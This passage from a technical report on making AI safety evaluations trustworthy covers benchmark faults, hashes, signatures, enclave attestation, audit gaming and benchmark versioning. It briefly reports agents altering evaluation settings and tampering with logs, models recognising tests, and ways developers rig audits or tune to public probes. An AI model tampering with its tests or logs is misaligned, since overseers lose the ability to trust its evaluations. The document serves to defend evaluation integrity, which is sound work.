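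Other reports establish a fault without giving its effect on the final score. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) describes a widely used testing program that misclassified more than 8,000 items in BBQ, a test of social bias, because it assumed fixed positions for the "unknown" answers. AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents. The US AI Safety Institute's modified version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, fixes bugs in the original tasks and removes some low-quality ones. A team with results from the original version can't tell from the description of these changes whether its score would change.

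### The coding benchmark that OpenAI stopped reporting

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. Each task describes a problem in real software, and hidden tests check the model's fix. Developers treated the scores as a standard measure of coding ability, which OpenAI also tracks under its policy on severe risks.

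Progress on SWE-bench Verified then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In most of the flawed tasks, the hidden tests required one specific way of writing the repair or checked for features that the description didn't mention.

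OpenAI had picked tasks that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That figure corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, an honest model could score at most about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning used knowledge of later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact task description for some tasks.

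Unfair tests lower the score, while memorised answers raise it. OpenAI didn't publish a corrected score, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The benchmark measures ability rather than safety, so the risk of false assurance comes from scores that are too low. If a developer uses a low score as evidence that a model can't do something dangerous, unfair tests make the model look safer, while memorised answers are more likely to cause a false alarm.

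### Small effects and undetected faults

Some faults barely change a result. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, describes a bug that could attach stored results to the wrong prompts after an interrupted run, because the program checked only how many results it had saved and not whether the list of prompts had changed. After the researchers repaired the affected results, ten of fifteen rows were identical to the published ones, mainly because most of the misplaced records were for harmless prompts that the reported measures didn't use. Anthropic lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on a web-search benchmark from 86.81% to 86.57% after a better check flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the model still solved eight of them.

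METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, and the new estimates mostly stayed within the old margins of error. A mistake in the statistical analysis mattered more, and when METR (2026) corrected it in March, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%.

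These case reports can't show how common such faults are, because undetected faults go unreported. The published cases probably aren't typical either. Large errors are more interesting to write about than small ones, and an unexpectedly bad safety result is more likely to prompt an investigation than an unexpectedly good one. Faults that make a product look safe may therefore be under-represented.

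Finding one fault can also be a reason to expect more. Anthropic discovered that its filters for biological-weapons content had been switched off for conversations with contractors, which was a gap in a safeguard rather than in a test. The company concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

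A random sample of past runs, including those that looked fine, would give a fairer estimate, but sampling them requires stored outputs that few outsiders can obtain. Hu and colleagues looked for such outputs in the releases of 21 papers on diagnosing software failures. None of the releases included them for every method and dataset in the paper's main comparison.

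## What hashes, signatures and attestation can prove

If developers stored the outputs of every run, other people could check their results, provided nobody had altered the files since. Programmers have long had to check whether software has been altered, and safety testers can use the same tools, though none of them shows whether a test is good. The simplest is a version number typed by hand, and the strongest is a processor that signs a statement about the program it is running.

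| Tool | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version label, such as "1.4.2" | Which release the publisher says this is | Whether the bytes are the same as last time |
| Branch or tag | Which saved state a name points to today | Which one it pointed to last month |
| Commit identifier | Exactly which files a repository contained | Anything the code downloads when it runs |
| File hash | Whether two files have the same bytes | Who made the file, when, and whether it is correct |
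| Manifest of hashes | Whether any listed file has changed | Anything not on the list, and services that have no file |
| Signature | That the holder of a key approved these bytes | When they did so, and whether they were right |
| Public timestamp | That a file existed by a certain date | Whether other versions existed, and who had seen them |
| Hardware attestation | That a particular program ran in a protected environment | Whether the prompts and grader were suitable, and how many other runs there were |

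### Labels, commits and hashes

A version label is a string that the publisher chooses. A registry such as PyPI keeps one published file for each name and version number, but this depends on the registry's rules.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) compares the stronger and weaker references in Git, the system in which many programmers store their code. A branch moves by design whenever someone adds a commit. A tag is supposed to mark a fixed point, such as a release, but a maintainer can move or delete it. Git calculates a commit's identifier from the content, so changed content gets a new identifier. PyRIT's HarmBench loader names a commit, so it always fetches the same file. The date on a commit is much weaker evidence, because the person who makes the commit can set it.

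A file hash identifies the content of a single file, wherever it is stored. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file into a 64-character code. The code for the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so files with matching hashes are, for practical purposes, identical. Different hashes show that the files differ but not how, and the difference could be a new jailbreak or a stray space.

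### A manifest for a small suite

Suppose a team expands the greenhouse test into a suite of 200 coding requests with two graders. One checks package names as before, and the other is a hosted language model that reads the code for other dangers. The manifest could look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight characters:

| Component | Version or setting | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe file | 2.1, with 200 requests | 7c1e09ab |
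| Template | 1.3 | 52d8f7e0 |
| List of real packages | Collected 31 October 2024 | b93a416c |
| Scanner | garak 0.18.0 | 08ee5d27 |
| List of dependencies | Exact version of each | e61f90b4 |
| Instructions for the hosted grader | 4 | 3fa7c815 |
| Hosted grader | "judge-large" | None available |
| Settings file | Five responses per request | c42b7d93 |
| Gate script | At least 95% safe, errors count as unsafe | 9d05e3fa |

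Before each run, the pipeline recalculates the hashes and stops if one doesn't match. Suppose a colleague adds "use only Python's standard library" to one of the requests so that the answers are easier to run. A model that complies imports no outside packages, so the request no longer tests whether it would invent one. The hash of the probe file changes from 7c1e09ab to f04d6632, and the pipeline stops. To find the edit, the team needs to have kept the old file so it can compare it with the new one.

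The same manifest would miss these three faults:

- **A wrong label.** The package list includes Lanyado's "huggingface-cli", so the grader accepts it. The mistake was already there when the team hashed the list, and the hash matches on every run.
- **A changed grader.** The provider replaces the model behind "judge-large" with one that overlooks half of the dangerous code. The team's instructions to the grader are the same as before, and it has no model file to hash.
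- **Contamination.** Developers tuned the product on these 200 requests last year. The hash is correct, and in this case it confirms that the product is facing the very prompts it trained on.

The manifest also needs protection, because someone who can edit the probe file can probably edit the manifest stored beside it. The team can hash the manifest, which gives one code for the whole suite, and store that code where the people who edit the suite can't change it.

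### Who approved it, and by when

A person or organisation signs a manifest with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the usual security goal that even an attacker who has collected many signed messages can't produce a valid signature for a new one. A valid signature therefore shows that the key's holder approved these exact hashes, though the holder may never have read the prompts.

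A developer who holds the signing key can sign invented test results as well as real ones. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose that an independent service should hold the key, so that authors can't alter or disown a record of what their programs produced.

Signed results are still unusual. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the evaluation services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI signed their results, and OpenAI had scheduled its service to close on 30 November. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), which proposes a common format for testing AI agents, says that its reports are unsigned and that anyone who handles them could edit them. Its developers plan to add hashes of the manifest, the agent's version and the model identifiers, along with separate signatures for the report.

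To get a public timestamp, the team sends the manifest's hash to a service or public log that records when it arrived. The team can then prove in June that the suite existed in March, without having published any prompts. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Balan and colleagues explain that a commitment should be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the content, and binding, meaning its author can't later open it to show different content.

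A plain hash is binding but doesn't always hide the content. If a team publishes a separate hash for each prompt, a developer can hash every prompt in AdvBench and look for matches. The usual remedy is for the team to add a long random number to each prompt before hashing it, and to keep that number secret until they reveal the prompt.

A timestamp also can't show that a team made only one commitment. The team could register ten suites in March, then in June reveal only the one its product passed.

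### Showing that the test ran

A team could sign and timestamp a manifest, never run the suite, and make up the score. Keita and Homan ask readers to guess which of two results tables came from a real experiment, then reveal that both are made up.

Hardware attestation provides evidence of what ran. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an outsider checks one:

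1. The system hashes each layer of the enclave's software as it loads.
2. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key.
3. The outsider supplies a random number that the signed report must contain, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. The outsider compares the hashes with the expected ones and sends data only if they all match.

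The expected hashes are useful only if the outsider knows which software they correspond to. If the source code is public and always builds into the same bytes, anyone can rebuild the software and compare the hashes.

Bicakci (2026) explains in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that attestation can show that the declared model and scoring rules processed an unaltered grant application, but not that the resulting decision was good.

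### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves for AI safety benchmarks. They assume that the company won't hand over its model, that the auditor won't show the company its test, and that neither trusts the owner of the computers. Their protocol has three steps:

1. **Prepare.** If the model M is too large for the enclave, the enclave makes a compressed version, Mq, and publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the two.
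2. **Audit.** The company and the auditor each check the enclave's report. The company then sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted audit code AC and audit dataset AD. The enclave runs the audit and publishes one overall result, R, with an attestation in a public log.
3. **Use.** When the company offers the model to customers, another enclave loads it and shuts down if its hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and R.

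The audit's attestation is meant to bind these items together:

hash of Mq + hash of AC and AD + hashes of the enclave's software → R

If a company changed the model after the audit, or an auditor changed a prompt, the new hash would not match the one in the log. However, the paper's pseudocode for the audit step signs only the hashes and publishes the score, R, separately. A real system would have to sign R as well, or someone could publish a false score beside a genuine attestation.

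The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, compressed to 4 bits per number. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks and compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs language models. The GPU ran the model at 16 bits. These are the costs and two of the scores:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Toxic answers | Correct answers (MMLU) |
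|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 2.4% | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 2.0% | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 1.7% | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 2.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave had little effect on the scores. The toxicity rates measured in the enclave and on the GPU differ by one answer in 500, and the compressed model did about as badly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, outside the enclave as inside it.

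The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one. Schnabl and colleagues also report that it cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that ratio matches their table's price for ordinary processors ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). The enclave's price gives a ratio of about 48 ($5.80 ÷ $0.12). Most of the extra cost over a GPU comes from running a language model without one, and they expect that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

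Everyone has to trust the hardware maker, which is Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave, for instance by giving the system false information about where data sits in memory. Repeating the audit on different makers' hardware would let readers choose which attestation to trust, but it would also create more places where the secret model and prompts could leak. If the company audits Mq and then deploys M, the attestation shows that one came from the other but doesn't show that they are equally safe.

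By November 2026, Trask and colleagues had used an enclave with a GPU to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from a reserve set of AILuminate that no model had ever processed. Citing earlier NVIDIA figures, they put the computing overhead below 5%, and they report that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle.

That test relied heavily on trust in Google, which owned both the model and the cloud. Outsiders couldn't inspect all of the code that ran the model or rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluation institute AVERI knew about the limit on code inspection and accepted the arrangement. AVERI's own staff judged the answers, so the attestation probably doesn't cover the verdicts.

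Hashes taken when software loads may not reflect later changes. Agents under test at OpenAI altered evaluation settings in July 2026, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports attempts to tamper with logs. A pipeline therefore has to check a suite's integrity during the run as well as before it. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt as soon as a model altered its test software. For that to work, the enclave would have to keep checking its files after loading them or prevent the model from writing to them.

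### Why the model has to come before the test

A company can also prove a score without special hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, it can convince an auditor that a secret model reached, say, 95% accuracy on a given dataset, without revealing anything else about the model. The company first publishes a commitment to the model, so it can't later swap in a different one.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a proof can be valid and still give the auditor almost no evidence of how the model behaves on new data. In many schemes, the auditor reveals the dataset before the company commits to a model, so the company can build a model specially for that dataset.

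Their example is an insurer that saves money by wrongly denying claims. It wants to pass an accuracy audit, so it prepares its training data as follows:

1. It includes every claim in the audit dataset, with the correct decision.
2. For each of those claims, it adds near copies, each with one feature raised or lowered very slightly, and labels them all "deny". A claim with 20 features gets 40 near copies.
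3. It trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes/no questions, in the normal way.

The decision tree makes the right decision on every claim in the audit and denies almost everything else. A further proof that the insurer trained the model correctly wouldn't help, because the insurer did train it correctly, on data rigged to produce these decisions.

Luck and colleagues tried variants of this attack on six public datasets, including census and credit records. They held out 30% of each dataset as new data and used 1,000 cases for the audit, or 500 for the smallest dataset. In one attack, the model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data but less than 30% accurate on new data from the same source. They also attacked a fairness audit on three datasets. The model favored men and women almost equally in the audit, but its decisions on new data depended almost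 entirely on sex.

The attacks also worked when the company knew only part of the audit data. Comparing the training data with the audit data didn't reliably expose the attacks, because the company could add copies of the audit cases until the two sets looked alike in standard statistical tests.

Of nine published schemes reviewed, three are vulnerable to the attack, three would be vulnerable if the dataset were public, and three resist it. The cryptography works as designed, but it certifies a score on one dataset, while auditors want to know how the model will behave in use.

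Similarly, a developer could tune a model to refuse the prompts in a published probe pack. An attested run would then produce a perfect score, and every hash would be correct. The scheme in *Attestable Audits* can prevent this when the auditor keeps the dataset secret, but its prototype used public benchmarks, so a company could have prepared for them.

### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the order, so that the company commits to its model before the auditor draws a fresh sample of cases. The company then proves its score on that sample. Because the model can't depend on cases that the auditor hasn't drawn yet, the score is some evidence of how the model performs on other cases from the same source.

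Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and allows a margin δ for chance. The auditor accepts the model if its error rate on n fresh cases is at most t + δ. The probability that a model with a true error rate of t or less fails, or that one with a rate above t + 2δ passes, is in each case at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 points, this is 2e^(−8), or about 0.07%. If t is 5%, the auditor accepts an observed error rate of up to 7%, and a pass supports the claim that the true rate is at most 9%. Halving the margin with the same certainty takes four times as many cases. With only 520 cases, the size of AdvBench, the margin would have to be 8.8 points, so a pass would support only the claim that the true rate is at most about 23%. The bound described earlier is far tighter, but it applies only when a run has no failures.

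The repair takes a lot of work because the company usually sees the test cases during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. The alternatives are more demanding cryptography that keeps the cases hidden throughout, or continuous checks on real users' queries. The repair also doesn't help with claims that involve no test set, such as that training protected people's private data.

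Luck and colleagues prove that the accuracy attack works on decision trees. Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary, and they didn't test language models. The guarantee covers only cases like those the auditor samples from, so a pack that resembles no real attack would be a poor source of test cases even if every prompt were new.

### What a hosted model's name refers to

An auditor who examines a router's firmware (its built-in software) can publish the firmware's hash, and anyone with the same type of router can then check whether the audit applies to theirs. The hash identifies the software the auditor examined, but it doesn't make the router secure.

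Ristea and Mavroudis explain that a hosted model's name directs a request to a service that combines model weights, hidden instructions, safety filters, settings and hardware, and that the provider can change any of these without changing the name. They call a reference stable if it leads to the same configuration for all the users, and throughout the period, that a safety claim is supposed to cover. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable and withdrew it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so a researcher who had tested it a week earlier couldn't tell from the name whether the findings still applied.

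Some of OpenAI's responses have included a "system fingerprint", a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind the answer. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes, with the same prompt, settings and account throughout. They collected 11,600 for each of six model names:

| Name requested | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
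|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Four of the names include a date, which developers usually take to mean a fixed version, yet each of these had at least 37 fingerprints. Different servers or routine software updates might explain all of the variation, so it doesn't show that OpenAI changed the models' weights. But OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and an outsider can't separate harmless changes from those that affect safety. OpenAI has also marked the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer interface doesn't include it.

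For a hosted grader or system under test, the manifest contains only a name. The provider could solve this by running the service in an enclave and attesting to its configuration. Without the provider's help, a tester can send a fixed set of questions at intervals and watch for changes in the answers, much as Li monitors a grader with stored answers. This will probably reveal ordinary updates in time, but a provider who recognises the questions could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some questions public, so that others can repeat the check, and rotating a private set. If only the answers to the private questions change, the provider may have adapted to the public ones.

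### Many runs, one report

A developer can also mislead readers with a genuine result by running a test many times and publishing only the best run. Trask and colleagues cite research that found one AI company tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer.

In the earlier Promptfoo example, where each run uses new prompts, a product that should fail its gate passes by chance about one time in four. If the team runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is

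1 − 0.75^5 = 76%

The team could have that run signed, timestamped and attested, and everything in the report would be true.

Keita and Homan built K-Veritas, a tool that addresses part of this problem. The user puts its name in front of the usual command, and the tool records what the program prints, hashes the code, and measures processor and memory use. It sends a hash of all this to an independent service, which signs it. The service also registers every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, so the signed record includes the number of runs. One public record, of a small language model's training, lists a single run of 2 hours and 23 minutes.

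Runs made without the tool do not appear in the record. Someone with full control of the machine's operating system could also feed the tool false measurements.

Prior registration adds a public plan that the team can't change after seeing the results. Before the first official run, the team publishes the manifest's hash, the product version, the number of runs, the threshold, how missing answers will be treated and which result will count. If the team registers one run and reports the best of five, or never reports at all, readers can see that it departed from the plan. The plan doesn't prove that the reported numbers came from a real run, so Keita and Homan recommend combining registration with signed records.

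Registration also can't reveal practice runs the team made beforehand. Drawing fresh prompts after the team has registered its plan and committed to its model would make those runs less useful. The team could still legitimately use practice runs to find its safest version, but it couldn't pick a version because that version happened to pass the official prompts.

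## How maintained benchmarks stay both comparable and current

Fresh prompts make a test harder to prepare for, but they also make its results harder to compare from year to year. Benchmark maintainers face this conflict whenever they fix a bug or add a task. Most of the projects described here test what AI systems can do, and only a few test safety. But an attack success rate depends on its test as much as a capability score does.

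### A version number that marks broken comparisons

Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework. Each test has a two-part version such as "3-A". Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains that the maintainers raise the number when a change could affect scores, such as a change to the scoring rules, data, prompts or time limits. They change the letter when only the way of calling the test changes, such as when an option is renamed. An operator can still use results from 3-A after a move to 3-B, but may not be able to after a move to 4-A.

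The guide's example is MLE-bench, which has AI agents enter machine-learning competitions. On 26 February 2026 the test went from version 3-A to 4-B, mainly because the maintainers raised the time limit to six minutes per sample. In the guide, GPT-4o scores 0.909 on version 3, and GPT-5 scores 0.955 on version 4. A reader who overlooked the version change might credit GPT-5 with the whole gain, though the longer time limit could explain some or all of it.

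There are two remedies. The operator can run the old model again on the new version, or install the old version and run the new model on that:

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different versions | 0.909 | 0.955 | 0.046 |
| Both on version 4 | 0.920 | 0.955 | 0.035 |
| Both on version 3 | 0.909 | 0.940 | 0.031 |

According to the guide, the scores are only illustrative, so they aren't evidence about either model. With standard errors of 0.04 to 0.07, all three gaps could be due to chance. The first two scores match 20 and 21 successes out of 22.

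Rerunning old models can be expensive, because the operator has to repeat the test for every model in the comparison, and it's impossible if a provider has withdrawn one of them. Testing new models on the old version takes only one run per new model, but that version may have faults the maintainers have since fixed. It may also no longer fully work. A week before the change to the time limit, the maintainers had dropped a competition about right whales because it was unavailable, and installing an earlier version wouldn't bring it back.

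A longer time limit in a safety test could give an agent more chance to finish a harmful task, so the attack success rate might rise even if the agent hasn't changed. A shorter limit could make the same agent look safer.

The International Network recommends the version numbering that most software uses, such as "v1.0.0". The first number marks significant changes to a test's design, the second marks additions or adjustments, and the third marks bug fixes. These numbers show the kind of edit, which is a poor guide to its effect on scores. Dent's repairs to HealthCraft were all bug fixes, yet GPT-5.4's score more than doubled. Adding a hundred new jailbreaks would count as an addition, and could easily double an attack success rate. The version number in Inspect Evals is closer to what an operator needs to know, provided the maintainers judge each change correctly.

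### What a release has to cover

*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do office work on a computer, such as filing an expenses claim. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Its 108 tasks use 31 websites that the team hosts itself, because a real site could change its layout at any time.

Each release has a manifest, the kind of component list described earlier. It gives the task hashes, the machine images (saved copies of the operating system and its programs), and the versions of the tasks, websites and OSWorld code. To correct something, the team publishes a new release and leaves the old one unchanged. Every run records which release it used and whether the run was official, so nobody should confuse a developer's trial run with a benchmark result.

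The manifest doesn't list the model that grades some of the answers, so two results from the same release can come from different graders. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a later paper on a system for running agents, used the same release of 24 June 2026 as Yuan and colleagues, but used Qwen3.7-Plus as both the agent under test and the grader. Yuan and colleagues hadn't checked Qwen3.7-Plus as a grader. The four models they had checked agreed with human labels on 93.0% to 98.5% of checkpoints.

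Errors by model graders probably have little effect on the average score. Models grade only 11.53% of the total score, and ordinary code checks the rest. If a model grader got 7% of its share wrong, the average would move by at most about 0.8 points. However, each task has about 27 checkpoints, and the main measure counts a task as complete only if all of them pass, so one wrong verdict can turn a completed task into a failure.

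In *ROSE*, Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026) include the grading model in the name of their metric, which measures whether a database query written by an AI system answers the user's question. "ROSE" with the label "o3-2504" means that the April 2025 version of OpenAI's o3 did the grading. The label matters because agreement with human experts varies with the grading model. Cohen's κ, which measures this agreement, was 0.80 with o3, 0.70 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.64 with DeepSeek-R1.

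Such a label is easily lost when results are copied. Pei and colleagues explain that "ROSE" means the o3 version, then use the plain name for most of their later results, so someone copying one of those results might leave out the explanation. Labeling the version also doesn't ensure that o3 will stay available. DeepSeek-R1 agreed less well with the experts than o3 did, but its weights are public, so a team could store a copy and use the same grader for years.

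MTEB is a benchmark for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. In *Maintaining MTEB*, Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) version the task, dataset, model and code separately. If the maintainers remove duplicates from one dataset, operators can see which results used the old version and rerun only those evaluations.

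The scheme depends on the maintainers following their own rules. During a large rewrite to add more languages, they sometimes made incompatible changes in releases they had numbered as minor. Frequent users found this confusing, and the maintainers have since paid more attention to compatibility. A pipeline that accepted minor updates automatically could have started running a different test with nothing in the version number to show it.

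### Renewing a test without losing the comparison

Numbering a test's versions carefully doesn't stop it from becoming outdated. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the first OSWorld, but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 with its best settings. The old tasks left little room to measure further progress. The same happens with a set of safety tests when every current model refuses its jailbreaks.

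*OS-Omni* (2026), another test of agents that use computers, releases new tasks in numbered waves of 300. Unlike 0DIN's live feed, a wave stays the same after release, and every result comes with its wave number. The developers plan to keep the scoring procedure but make each wave harder than the last, with longer tasks and more applications. An unchanged agent should therefore score lower on the second wave than on the first. Anyone who wants to measure progress between waves has to run the same agent on both.

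Anthropic did this kind of comparison for its safety tool, Petri. In Petri, one model acts out a scenario from a short brief, called a seed, to see how the model under test behaves, and other models grade the conversation. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes meant to stop models from recognising the test. Anthropic rewrote the existing seeds to be more realistic and added a filter that sends implausible messages back for rewriting. It then ran ten models with and without each change.

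Together, the two changes reduced how often Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. The rewritten seeds alone reduced it by 21.7%, and the filter alone by 37.2%. These figures exclude any cases where a model recognised the test without saying so.

Most models misbehaved about as often in the new scenarios as in the old ones. Several took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, even though the models hadn't changed. When staff read the conversations, they found a likely cause in the new scenarios. To make them realistic, the team had placed the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation and surrounded it with routine material, and some models missed it. If Anthropic had tested only new models on the new scenarios, it could easily have mistaken the difference for an improvement in the models' safety.

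Petri 2.0 also added 70 entirely new seeds, for a total of 181. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models with one another, because an average depends on how many of the seeds could draw out a particular behaviour. Suppose a model has an average deception score of 0.10 on the 111 older seeds and 0.02 on the 70 new ones, few of which give it any reason to deceive. This is an invented example:

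(111 × 0.10 + 70 × 0.02) ÷ 181 = 0.07

The average falls by nearly a third even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic avoided this problem in its published comparison by running every model, old and new, on all 181 seeds. The earlier experiment with ten models left out the 70 new seeds, so it doesn't show how much those seeds changed the scores.

Amazon (2025) continually updated its internal safety tests while developing its Nova models. When red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, discovered new problems, staff added to the test sets to prevent overfitting. The team also checked that the models hadn't become worse on known risks.

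But when Amazon's red-teamers exposed a weakness, staff also collected similar examples for later rounds of training. A model could then do well on a new test prompt because it had trained on a similar one. Outsiders can't tell how well Amazon kept training and test prompts apart. A team that works this way could assign each new attack and all its variants to either training or testing before anyone starts on a fix.

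### Secret prompts and their hidden errors

A test can also stay useful for longer if developers never see its prompts. MLCommons publishes a demo set for AILuminate and has kept other prompts in reserve, including those that Trask and colleagues used in their enclave test. In October 2026, Scale AI released results from DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. It developed the test with NIST's AI centre and withheld the data from developers. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests.

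Keeping prompts secret is difficult when the system under test runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send the prompts there. In a new NIST programme, dataset owners and developers instead submit their datasets and models to NIST, which runs the tests in a closed environment (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to publish the scores with their uncertainty. The programme began in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, so it's too early to tell how well it works on a large scale.

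The main objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes, and even public tests contain many. Pei and colleagues audited a sample of questions from a well-known database benchmark and found that for about 25% of them, at least one annotator considered the official answer wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. These errors could make an agent look overconfident when it had solved a task and was rightly confident. When the researchers used only tasks that people had verified, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

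Comparing test sets can also reveal errors. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 collections of "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people install in AI agents. Thirty-four skills were labelled malicious in one collection and harmless in another, even though their content was the same apart from formatting. The main benchmark leaves out all 34.

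The usual reply is that a test can be kept secret from developers but still shown to others. In Wang and colleagues' own study, for example, the makers of two of the collections supplied 236 malicious files that they hadn't published. The owner of a secret safety test could likewise let independent reviewers read the prompts under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish each set after retiring it, along with the answers and grades. If the owner had published a hash of the prompts at the start, readers could then check that these were the ones it had used.

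This answers much, but not all, of the objection. A few reviewers will probably miss mistakes that hundreds of users would find. Publication after retirement also comes too late for any product that has already passed because of a faulty probe, though the owner can at least correct the old scores.

For public tests, developers can disclose what they trained on. MTEB's maintainers use these disclosures to calculate a "zero-shot score":

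zero-shot score = 1 − (benchmark datasets used in training ÷ all benchmark datasets)

A model that trained on 2 of 40 datasets would score 95%, because it had not trained on the other 38. At first, the leaderboard showed only models that scored 100% and models whose training data was unknown. This hid good models whose developers had disclosed training on some of the datasets, but not models whose developers had disclosed nothing. Users objected, and the maintainers now show the score as context instead of using it to exclude models. A safety leaderboard that excluded every model with known exposure to its probes would give developers the same reason not to disclose their training data.

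### An anchor set, a fresh set and an overlap run

An operator can combine these methods by running a pinned anchor set of probes alongside a fresh set that changes with every release. The anchor set shows whether the product is improving on the same attacks, while the fresh set shows how it handles current ones. NIST's report on statistics for AI tests, AI 800-3, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

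In this invented schedule, a team releases a product every three months. It has an anchor of 400 probes and writes 200 fresh ones for each release. It also runs the previous release on the new fresh set, which is the overlap run. The grader stays the same all year:

| Release | Anchor set | Fresh set | Previous release on the same fresh set |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, 1.0 | 5.0% | 7.0% | Not run |
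| June, 1.1 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| September, 1.2 | 3.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| December, 1.3 | 3.0% | 17.0% | 9.0% |

In June, the attack success rate on fresh probes rises from 7% to 12%. In the overlap run, the March release does slightly worse on the same probes, so the new attacks are harder and there is no sign that the product has deteriorated.

In December, the anchor result is the best of the year, but release 1.3 fails 34 of the 200 fresh probes, compared with 18 for release 1.2. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, so the product seems to have become more vulnerable to something the anchor doesn't test. With a limit of 15% on each set, the gate would stop the release because it fails 17% of the fresh probes. A team with only the anchor would ship it.

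The anchor also ages, so the team decides to replace it at the end of the year. Before doing so, it carries out the kind of bridge evaluation described earlier, running both anchors on the last two releases and on a reference model with weak safeguards:

| System | Old anchor | New anchor | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1.2 | 3.5% | 6.5% | +3.0 |
| Release 1.3 | 3.0% | 6.25% | +3.25 |
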